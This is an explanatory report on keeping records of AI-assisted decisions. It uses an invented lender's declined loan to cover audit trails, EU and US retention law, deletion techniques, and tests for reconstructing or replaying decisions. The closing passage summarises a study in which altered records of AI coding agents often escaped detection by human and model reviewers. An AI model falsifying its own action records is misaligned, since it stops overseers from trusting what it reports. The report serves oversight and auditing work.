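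The audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues serve a different purpose. They cover a language model from its training data to its use, and they record human decisions about the model as separate events. Such an event might be an "approval" of a new version, a "waiver" that allows an exception to the usual controls, or an "attestation" that an evaluation was complete. With such a trail, the lender could find out who had approved the cut-off of 560 and why.

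Their program doesn't store enough to explain an individual refusal, though. For each request to a model in use, it saves hashes of the request and the answer, and optionally a short preview, so the officer would need another log for the full text. The program also lets a supplier that won't share its logs publish a signed reference to an entry, with a hash and a few harmless details, so that an auditor can later check that the entry is genuine.

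Nakrani's AuditWeave is designed to let a reviewer work backwards from a conclusion. It has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation, which means a human signing off on an earlier step. For the loan, the officer could start at "declined" and follow the links to the score, the income and finally the payslip.

AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 without the hash chain. It checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. It detected all 2,000 alterations in a test that edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events. Nakrani says this result follows from how hash chains work, so the test mainly confirms that the code has no errors. The test didn't cover a forger who recalculates the whole chain, or an event that the software never recorded.

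PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where data came from. PROV connects data, the processes that used or produced it, and the people or software responsible. Souza and colleagues added AI agents and their tools, prompts, model calls and responses. In their example, from an Oak Ridge National Laboratory project to print metal parts layer by layer, a physics model scores the options for the next layer and an AI agent picks one. Each choice influences the next.

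With all of this in one graph, a user can trace a bad choice back to the sensor data and forward to every later layer it affected. A lender could use the same kind of search to find every decision based on a misread payslip. The preliminary evaluation demonstrated five queries on a process that imitated the planned one, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still in development. It didn't measure how often the system missed something.

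The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that PROV can express that one item used or came from another, but can't directly express that one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another. The lender's graph could show that the income figure came from the payslip, but it would need an extra kind of link to show that the net pay and deductions on the same page contradict that figure.

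The lender could combine these designs, taking the field list from the Decision Event Schema, the backward links from AuditWeave or PROV-AGENT, and the approval records from Ojewale and colleagues. None of the four tests checked whether someone who had been absent could work out what had happened from the records.

### Storage costs and lighter records

Suppose the text of a full loan record takes up 200 kilobytes, most of it the credit report, the prompt and the model's reply. A million decisions a year then need 200 gigabytes. Adding one half-megabyte payslip image per decision brings the total to 700 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the lender keeps everything for five years in three copies, it needs only about 10.5 terabytes.

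Speed isn't a problem either. A million decisions over 250 eight-hour working days is one every 7.2 seconds. If each case needs nine entries by the time it closes, the software has to save 1.25 entries a second. Oathpost, running on a laptop, typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while returning 99% of answers within half a second. Most of the delay in such systems comes from waiting for the disk rather than calculating hashes. Shaw cites a prototype that handled about 27,000 requests a second when it held records in memory, but only about 242 when it wrote each one to disk before answering.

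Costs matter more for systems that make decisions much faster. For these, Solozobov proposes three tiers of detail, with estimated sizes:

| Tier | Estimated size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Identifier, type of decision, outcome, whether there was an override, time and hashes |
| Sampled | 2–5 kB | The same, plus the inputs and a shortened account of the rules or model |
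| Full | 5–20 kB | All six groups |

At 100,000 decisions a second, full records of 20 kilobytes would fill about 173 terabytes a day. Solozobov considers full records infeasible above that rate. These sizes and limits are estimates, because nobody had yet measured the schema in operation. The estimated records are also much smaller than the lender's 200 kilobytes, partly because the schema recommends storing personal data as hashes. Solozobov suggests storing encrypted copies instead for inputs that someone may need to see again. The lender should encrypt the income, since the officer needs the figure itself.

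A lightweight record of the declined loan would read roughly "declined, 12 March, 15:00, no override". From this, the officer could rule out an override as the cause but couldn't tell whether the low income or the higher cut-off led to the decline. Keeping only the lightweight record would save the lender just under 700 gigabytes of storage a year.

The better argument for light records is that they contain less personal data and take less work to build and protect. If software only chooses which of two reminder emails a customer gets, the lender has little need for a copy of the customer's payslip to explain the choice. But a light record is risky because the lender can't add the missing inputs after someone complains.

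The rule for choosing between tiers should also allow for wrong risk scores. Solozobov suggests fuller records for decisions that exceed a set risk level, have low confidence or trigger an alert. The later paper by Solozobov gives the example of a payment that should have scored 0.85 for fraud risk but scored 0.62 because of outdated data, and so escaped review. A system that kept full records only for high scores would keep a light record of that payment.

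The lender should therefore choose which cases to record in full based on what is at stake for the person. It could keep full records of every refusal, every override and every loan above a certain amount, plus a random one in twenty of the remaining cases. If a fault affected 1% of 100,000 such remaining cases, the sample would include about 50 of the 1,000 affected, enough for a reviewer to investigate the cause.

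It could also write a full record for every case and trim the low-stakes records once the time for complaints has passed. The hash chain can survive this trimming. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the sensitive contents instead of the contents themselves, so the software can erase the contents and add an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still passes verification.

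## What the law requires to be kept, and what must be deleted

A lender that wants to delete some of its records once the time for complaints has passed needs to check several laws to find out how long it must keep them and how long it may. The EU AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some logs, data protection law limits how long an organisation may hold personal data, and US rules vary by industry.

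### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems, which include most AI used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but for most systems it doesn't list which events. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, the logs must help people notice new risks or significant changes to the system, help the provider follow its performance after the sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

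Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a watchlist. The log has to include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

A defence lawyer could use such a log to find the image behind a match, which many of the American police reports on facial recognition never mentioned. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the similarity score or the other candidates, and it doesn't specify how to identify the database. If the log contains only the database's name, and staff add and remove faces every week, nobody can repeat the search from the log.

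Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires, so a bank may need to keep them for longer.

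A lender has to keep only the logs "under its control", so if the software runs on a supplier's servers and the lender can't get at the logs, only the supplier has to keep them. The Act is much stricter about technical documentation, which providers have to keep for ten years. An inspector looking into a refusal three years later might therefore be able to read how the system was designed to work but find no record of what it did that day.

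### When the duties begin

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), both from law firms, give the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

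The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new date, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A lender could therefore use a scoring program from 2026 for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Lowering the program's cut-off score from 570 to 560 might not count as a significant change.

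The Act might not cover the lender's one-line formula. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The formula probably falls outside the Act if a credit manager chose the weights of −300 and 8, but is more likely to be covered if software learned them from past loans.

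### A lawful log that can't explain a refusal

Suppose the lender introduces a newly built machine-learning system in January 2028, so the Act applies. On 15 March it refuses an applicant whose files are just like those of the declined loan: the income now on file should have led to an approval. The system's log for the day contains these entries:

| Time | Log entry | How it serves Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
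| 08:00 | Scoring program started, version 3.1 | Shows whether the system has changed |
| 14:52 | Case 90217 scored and sent to underwriter 17 | Lets the lender monitor how staff use the system |
| 15:00 | Case 90217 closed, no errors or unusual inputs | Could reveal a risk |
| 18:00 | 412 applications scored, 31% below the cut-off | Lets the supplier follow performance |

A low income figure, a higher cut-off or an override could each have produced these entries. An income of €2,451 wouldn't be unusual, the cut-off might be stored in a settings file that can change without changing the version number, and the underwriter might have accepted or rejected the recommendation. The log serves all three purposes in Article 12 but doesn't help the complaints officer work out which of the three happened.

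An authority might still decide that this log records too little for a credit system, because the Act requires traceability that suits the system's purpose. Nobody can be sure yet, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could make Article 12 more precise. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis for logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

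Neither was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and Zhao reported that it was still at that stage in September. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, already uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but offers only the 2025 draft.

The draft logging standard, EN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN's catalogue page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's duties begin. To save time, the European standards bodies may skip the final vote if the responses are positive and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Commission must also list a standard in the EU's Official Journal before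 companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply. The logging standard has not been listed, though a quality management standard was on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules.

Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of the international standard, providers choose which events to log according to risk. They must "explain and justify" their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits they set for privacy. The draft lists inputs, outputs, decisions and user overrides as things that logs *can* contain, and redress for users as a possible aim. How much a credit system records would therefore depend heavily on how seriously its provider took the risk of wrongly refusing someone.

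The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The four log entries for case 90217 might come close to meeting that definition, because a system can work as designed even when the income it is given is wrong.

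Another part of the draft could help the applicant more. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider has to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An applicant who lost a house after being refused a loan would probably consider that harm irreversible, even if the lender could approve the loan later. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a log could record that an update failed to arrive.

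### What the applicant may ask

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer has to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions in which a human made the final choice, so it would fit the lender's process well. But Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to keep the specific evidence behind the explanation.

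The date Article 86 took effect is also open to argument. The 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has arguably applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed to December 2027. A person who relies on Article 86 before then can expect the deployer to dispute whether it applies.

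The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit bureau that ran the check, cited trade secrets and wouldn't fully explain it.

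The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she might not understand it. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

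For the original declined loan, an explanation of this kind might read: "We used a monthly income of €2,451. With an income of €2,682 and the same debts and job, the system would have recommended approval." The applicant would see that the income was wrong. The lender can write this explanation only if it still has the figures and the cut-off from the day of the decision.

This GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. If underwriters accept nearly every recommendation without checking, the lender's decisions may count as automated too. A file that omits the underwriter's response to the recommendation could therefore leave the officer unsure which law gives the applicant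 a right to an explanation.

### The GDPR's limits on keeping records

The same regulation restricts what the lender may keep for the purpose. Article 5 requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It doesn't set a fixed period, so the lender has to choose one, justify it and be able to prove that it keeps to it.

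In 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million because its archive had no way to delete tenants' data, including payslips and bank statements, once the company no longer needed it. The company challenged the fine, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities can fine a company directly, but only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

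Deleting records too early can also deprive people of their rights, as the court recognised in the Rijkeboer case (2009). A Rotterdam resident asked which outsiders the city had given his data to over the previous two years. The city could answer for only one year, because it automatically deleted older disclosure records while keeping the underlying data for much longer. The court held that this wasn't a fair balance unless storing the records for longer would be an excessive burden. The case concerned an older law and lists of recipients, not the inputs to a decision. Still, a lender that kept a refusal on file for ten years but deleted the reasons after six months would be in a similar position.

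The GDPR can therefore permit a decision record with a clear purpose and an end date. It also lets an organisation refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim or is legally required to keep it. Under Article 18, an applicant who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the lender to keep it after the lender no longer needs it.

### A complaint in the ninth month

Suppose the lender's logs for case 90217 were more complete than the four entries above and included the income, the cut-off and the underwriter's response, but the lender deletes its logs after exactly six months. The lender refuses the applicant on 15 March 2028, and the software deletes the logs on 15 September. The applicant complains on 20 November, in the ninth month after the refusal.

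The officer finds the word "declined" and a current income of €2,860, the same evidence as if the lender had never recorded the inputs. Even if the lender met the six-month minimum, the retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, and six months looks hard to defend for credit if people commonly complain later. The file would still exist under the 25-month US rule for lenders, but that period doesn't cover every claim, since US applicants generally have five years to sue over discrimination in lending.

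A complaint made before the deadline can fail too. The GDPR normally gives the lender a month to reply to a request for an explanation. If the applicant asks on 1 September, the software could delete the logs on 15 September, before the lender replies. The lender should suspend deletion on the day a request arrives, before anyone has assessed it. It could also print the deletion date on the refusal letter, because applicants can't ask the lender to preserve logs they don't know about.

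### US retention rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. The length and contents of a record depend on who makes the decision:

| Decision or activity | Minimum period | What the organisation has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 25 months | The application and other recorded information used to evaluate it |
| Employment in California | Four years | Data used in or produced by an automated decision system |
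| Police reports in California, under SB 524 | As long as the official report | The first AI draft and an audit trail |
| Securities brokers' business communications | Three years | The communications, whether or not a person wrote them |

California's employment rule, which took effect on 1 October 2025, doubled the record-keeping period from two years to four. The four years run from the date of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer has to keep the relevant records until the case is over.

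This rule comes closer than the AI Act to requiring what reconstruction needs, because it covers the data behind individual decisions. If an employer's software ranks all 200 applicants but shows a recruiter only the top ten, the other 190 positions are also data that the system produced, so the employer has to keep them. The rule also covers data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. But it doesn't expressly list the model version or the sampling settings, so an employer might have all the applicants' data and still be unable to repeat the ranking.

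Securities firms' existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a panel of lawyers, compliance managers and technology providers organised by Red Oak, a technology firm. The panel said that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had set retention rules specifically for AI.

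A message that a chatbot sends to a client about an investment is a business communication like any other. It is much less clear whether a firm must keep a prompt that an adviser typed while preparing for a meeting. FINRA's 2026 oversight report only suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking model versions.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that US agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their interactions with AI. But they don't believe that every prompt is an official record.

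### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for federal prosecutors who evaluate how companies control their use of AI. The government now officially calls AI "Super Intelligence", but the term covers ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models.

Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The account should include human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions. Prosecutors may ask whether independent staff can reconstruct what an AI agent did across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. They should also ask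 whether a decision to use zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

The guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, according to its cover page, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company doesn't break the law just by keeping poor records. Prosecutors can find its controls inadequate without proving that anyone intended a crime, and they can credit a company for sensible controls that failed to prevent one.

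The memorandum still gives companies a strong incentive to keep better records, because prosecutors consider such controls when deciding whether to bring charges. But the loan applicant can't use it to demand a file. As Robinson points out, nobody yet knows how prosecutors will treat a decision to keep less data to comply with privacy law. This is a difficult question for companies that operate in both the United States and Europe.

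### Who can keep the evidence under zero data retention

Under *zero data retention*, a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. For example, a provider may keep text that it suspects of breaking its rules. The lender can still keep its own copies.

To keep its own record, the lender sends every request through a program on its own servers. The program saves the prompt, forwards it to the AI provider, and saves the answer before passing it to the underwriter. If the provider returns the model version and a request number, the program saves them in the same entry. Only the lender then stores applicants' data, instead of both the lender and the provider.

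Under this arrangement, nobody outside the lender can confirm that its copy is genuine. An employee could edit a saved answer before a hash chain protected it, and the provider would have no original to compare it with. To solve this without storing any text, the provider could hash the prompt and answer together, sign the hash with a private key and return the signature. A reviewer could later use the provider's public key to check that the lender's copy matched what the provider had processed.

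Zero data retention makes faults on the provider's side harder to investigate. If a server problem affected the March answers and the provider discovered it in May, the provider couldn't search old answers for signs of it. The lender would have to search its own copies, and could do so only if the provider told its customers about the fault.

### The case for keeping less

Records that could help applicants could also harm them if exposed. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. A leak of a lender's full decision records would be worse, because they include payslips, debts and addresses.

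The number of records at risk grows with the retention period. The invented lender, making a million decisions a year, would hold about 500,000 records at any time if it deleted them after six months, and five million if it kept them for five years. It could reduce the total by keeping full records of refusals for five years but of approvals for only six months. If it refused a fifth of applicants, it would then hold about 1.4 million. But anyone investigating discrimination would need approved applications for comparison, so the lender should also keep a sample of these, without names, for five years.

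Records can also end up in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the people recorded. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and it applied to new conversations until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to OpenAI, the preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it doesn't store their conversations.

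Keeping full prompts in loan files also creates a risk of surveillance and other uses unrelated to explaining a refusal. Once the files are in one searchable place, the police or an immigration agency could use them to find out where people work, how much they owe and whether they have mentioned an illness. The lender might also be tempted to use them for marketing.

These are good reasons not to save everything forever, but weaker reasons to delete the inputs to a refusal before the applicant has had time to complain. Deleting them that early is meant to protect the applicant's privacy, but it also removes the applicant's evidence. A reasonable compromise is to store decision records separately from the monitoring logs, let only a few staff open them, record each access, and delete the sensitive parts on a fixed date.

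### Deleting part of a record

An organisation may want to delete an applicant's income but keep proof that it made a decision and followed its procedure. Removing the figure is difficult because copies may remain in dozens of backups, and changing an old entry breaks any hash chain that covers it.

One solution is to encrypt the income figure from the start and destroy the key later. The software creates a separate random key for each case, encrypts the sensitive fields with it and stores the key elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the key, which makes the income unreadable in the main database and every backup at once. The hash chain remains valid because it covers the encrypted text, which stays in place. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, so they are much easier to control than a million payslips.

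This works only if no copy of the key survives. If the lender backs up its keys along with its data, anyone with the backup can still read the data. The income may also survive unencrypted in an email, a search index or the underwriter's notes. If someone later breaks the encryption, old copies of the encrypted text could become readable, so the lender should delete those too wherever it can.

Replacing the income with an ordinary hash is much less safe, because anyone can find it by hashing all 10,000 likely incomes and looking for a match. The same applies to dates of birth, since a century has only about 36,500 days. New York City made this mistake in 2014, when it released data on 173 million taxi trips with the drivers' licence numbers and taxi numbers hashed. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan noticed that both followed simple patterns, hashed every possible number and recovered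 the originals in under two hours.

A *keyed hash* prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation:

t = H(k, v)

Here v is the value, k is the key and t is the stored result. Someone who steals t can't test a guess at the income, such as €2,451, without k. If the applicant produces a payslip showing €2,451, the lender's software uses k to calculate the keyed hash of that figure and compares it with t. Once the lender destroys k, nobody can make the comparison.

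| What the lender stores | What staff can do with it | Effect of destroying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted income | Read the figure | Nobody can read it |
| Keyed hash of the income | Check a figure that someone suggests | Nobody can check or guess it |
| Plain hash of the income | Check a figure that someone suggests | There is no key, so anyone with the hash can still guess it |

A keyed hash doesn't hide the income from lender staff who have the key, because they can try all 10,000 values.

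Deleting one field may not be enough, because the remaining fields can reveal it. Suppose the lender destroys the key to the income of €2,451 but leaves the debt payments of €858, the two years in the job and the score of 551 readable. The formula gives a debt ratio of (640 + 16 − 551) ÷ 300 = 0.35, and dividing €858 by 0.35 gives an income of about €2,451. Because the score is rounded, the exact income could be anywhere from about €2,440 to €2,463, but that range is too narrow for the income to count as deleted.

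The lender would also have to delete the debt figure and the credit report it came from, and replace the score with "below 560". The officer could still rule out a higher cut-off and an override, but could no longer tell which income the system had used.

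## Testing whether past decisions can be reconstructed

A lender that deletes some fields and keeps others can test whether the remaining records are enough by asking someone who had no part in a sample of old decisions to reconstruct them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* checks studies of trading agents for five things that such a person would need: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five.

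### A reconstruction test

Before anyone opens a file, the lender writes down the statements that the reviewer will check, because a reviewer who reads the file first may ask only questions that can be answered from it. Zhao likewise advises auditors to decide in advance on the policy, the period, the records, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The lender then picks decisions at random and gives the reviewer the records of each one. The reviewer may not contact the staff who made the decisions, because an underwriter who remembered a case could supply information missing from the records, and the test would no longer show whether the records are sufficient on their own.

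The sample should come from a separate list, such as the letters sent to applicants, because a sample taken from the lender's decision records would miss any decision that was never recorded. It should also include decisions whose complaints period is about to end. If monitoring traces disappear after 30 days, a test of last week's decisions won't reveal the loss.

The reviewer scores each statement as *established* if it is true in every history that fits the records, *contradicted* if it is false in all of them, and *undecidable* otherwise. For an undecidable statement, the reviewer also notes which missing record would have settled it. For the declined loan, the scores would be:

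| Statement | Original files | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| The lender declined the application | Established | Established |
| The system used an income of €2,860 | Undecidable | Contradicted |
| The cut-off was 560 | Undecidable | Established |
| The underwriter accepted the recommendation | Undecidable | Established |
| The income used matched the payslip | Undecidable | Contradicted |

Only "undecidable" counts as a failure of the records. "Contradicted" means the records were complete enough to expose the mistake. If the lender counted contradictions as failures, its staff would have a reason to keep vaguer records.

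Reviewers also make mistakes. Zhao proposes an experiment to measure them but has not yet run it. Experimenters would plant violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and count the reviewers' correct verdicts and false accusations. The lender could add a few such files to its sample. If it removes the cut-off from one file and the reviewer still reports 560 as established, the reviewer probably copied the number from today's settings.

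### How many decisions to test

A table from the US food inspection agency, FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), uses this formula:

p = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Here v is the share of all items with a violation, n is the number of items drawn at random, and p is the chance of finding at least one violation. If 5% of the lender's decisions were undecidable, the probability that a sample of 59 includes at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. A lender that finds no failures in 59 decisions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 5%. To say the same of a 1% rate, it needs 299 decisions without a failure. At two hours per file, one reviewer would need about three weeks for the smaller sample and 15 weeks for the larger.

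Auditors commonly accept limits like these. Guidance from HUD OIG (2011), the US housing department's watchdog, suggests a confidence level of 90%, 95% or 99% and a tolerable exception rate of 5% to 10%, with no exceptions expected in the sample. But for a lender that makes a million decisions a year, a failure rate just under 5% could leave almost 50,000 people without an explanation.

Even one failure weakens the conclusion. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American accountants' guide, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.0% for a sample of 300 with no failures. One failure raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

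The lender also has to report every sample it draws. With a true failure rate of 5%, about one in 20 samples of 59 would contain no failures by luck. A lender that drew ten samples would have a 39% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

A general sample can miss rare cases. If underwriters override 2% of recommendations, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing no overrides. The lender should therefore draw a separate sample of overrides, and another of any group whose records are likely to have gaps, such as people who apply on paper.

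### Reading a replay

A second test is to replay the decision, after first checking whether the records allow it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes software that checks six conditions, including the exact model version, the full input and a way to recreate the effects of any tools. The software then rates a replay as possible, degraded or impossible and lists the missing evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, doesn't guarantee exact replay of hosted models and treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment.

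The reviewer must also decide how to handle outside tools. Pang and colleagues distinguish three options: reuse the recorded response, run a read-only copy of the tool, or substitute a program that returns a chosen result or failure. The reviewer can use the saved credit report from March to test whether the rest of the process repeats, or request a new report to see how the process handles the applicant's current debts.

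Khatchadourian (2026) warns in *Replayable Financial Agents* that saved responses aren't enough to replay a decision if the agent makes a different request during the replay. The reviewer also needs a rule for handling requests without a saved response.

If the results differ, the reviewer can check the possible causes that Pang and colleagues list: changes in the data or policies, changes in the model or its settings, differences in the tools, chance, and deliberate changes to the process. Comparing the recorded and replayed inputs, versions and tool responses can expose most of these. Repeating the replay helps show whether chance is the cause. Hosted models can vary between identical runs, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often the actions match. When the evidence can't settle whether a difference matters, Pang and colleagues label it "unresolved".

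Match rates depend on how they are measured, including how many runs are compared. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree about 43% of the time. A lender comparing two suppliers by how often every run agrees should therefore use the same number of runs for both.

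A replay can also match the original decision when the input data was wrong, because a match confirms only the calculation. Replaying the complete record of the declined loan would produce the same score of 551 and the same recommendation to decline, since it would use the same misread income of €2,451.

When an agent is rerun, it may reach the same decision by different steps. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on two sets of invented financial tasks. One model was run three times on each of 50 data problems. All three runs recorded the same decision for 84% of the problems, but they called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In a case about a negative share price, all three runs recorded the decision "quarantine", but only the first called the tool for escalating the problem to a person.

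Some of the matching decisions may not have come from the model. When the test program couldn't find an allowed decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which for these data problems was "quarantine". The surviving records don't show which decisions were defaults.

### Ten questions for a decision record

A reviewer may be able to replay a decision without knowing what it meant or how to contest it. In a November 2026 paper, Brandes lists four things a reader should be able to do with only a decision record and the items it cites: explain the decision, establish what people may and may not rely on it for, re-derive it, and challenge it.

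If a decision rested on human judgment, the record can still meet the re-derivation requirement by stating which part nobody can repeat.

From these uses Brandes derives ten questions. The argument for each is to imagine a record that answers the other nine and ask which of the four uses would fail. Applied to the complete loan record, they expose several gaps:

| Question | Answer in the loan record |
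|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The applicant asked for a €20,000 loan |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The score was within ten points of the cut-off |
| What material was considered? | The payslip, customer data and credit report |
| Who or what decided? | Underwriter 17, who accepted the recommendation |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The formula gave 551, and the cut-off was 560 |
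| What was the result, and where and how long does it apply? | Declined, with no period given |
| What does the result not establish? | Missing |
| What must remain true for it to hold? | Missing |
| Can someone re-derive it, and what can't they repeat? | The seven numbers are there, but no note on the underwriter's judgment |
| How and where can someone challenge it? | Missing, unless the refusal letter explains it |

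The gaps could affect the applicant, because an employee who later reads "declined" might assume the lender would refuse this person any loan, when it had considered only a €20,000 loan.

Brandes distinguishes four properties. *Conformance* means that the record has the correct form, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that its answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, and checking this requires evidence from outside the record. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. To be sufficient, a record must be adequate and true, whatever the merits of the decision.

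To show how little a check of form can detect, Brandes wrote three records of invented decisions and made 164 copies, each with one defect. The decisions concerned a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial. The basic format check rejected only copies that lacked a required part:

| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the basic check |
|---|---|---|
| A required part deleted | 51 | 51 |
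| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts made inconsistent | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the other 113 copies. Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so these figures don't estimate how often a format check would catch errors in real records. The basic check also accepted a record in which all 19 fields answering the ten questions were empty, which is more revealing. Five example records that Brandes had published earlier passed all four checks, although they had identical text about how to challenge the decision despite concerning different subjects.

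Two more records passed every check. One contained a false statement that the people labelling the data had agreed unanimously, and nothing in it showed that they had disagreed. The other was an accurate record of a decision that misapplied a rule, so a reader could find the error by applying the rule to the listed evidence.

For a test on real records, Brandes took 25 statements from a public database created under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts. The database has fields for full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether someone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it.

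Platforms could have covered these four questions in free text, but only two of the 25 statements addressed any of them. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The missing appeal information may be less serious than it looks, because the Act requires platforms to include it in the notice they send to the user. Brandes didn't examine those notices.

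A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, with no independent human coder. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day. The results also depend on the coding rule. Under a stricter reading, the number of statements without an explanation rises from 18 to 24. Brandes also did not test whether people understand decisions better with these records. The lender could test this by giving one reviewer the old files and another the fuller records of the same cases.

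### Complete-looking records that are false or selective

Outsiders who understand a record well can still be poor at spotting a false one. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues gave people and language models the records that five programs had written while running AI coding agents. With the records, three language models correctly named the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of the main set of runs. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%.

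The researchers then made one change to each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones. A good score in the lender's reconstruction test would therefore show that its records are usable, but not that they are true.

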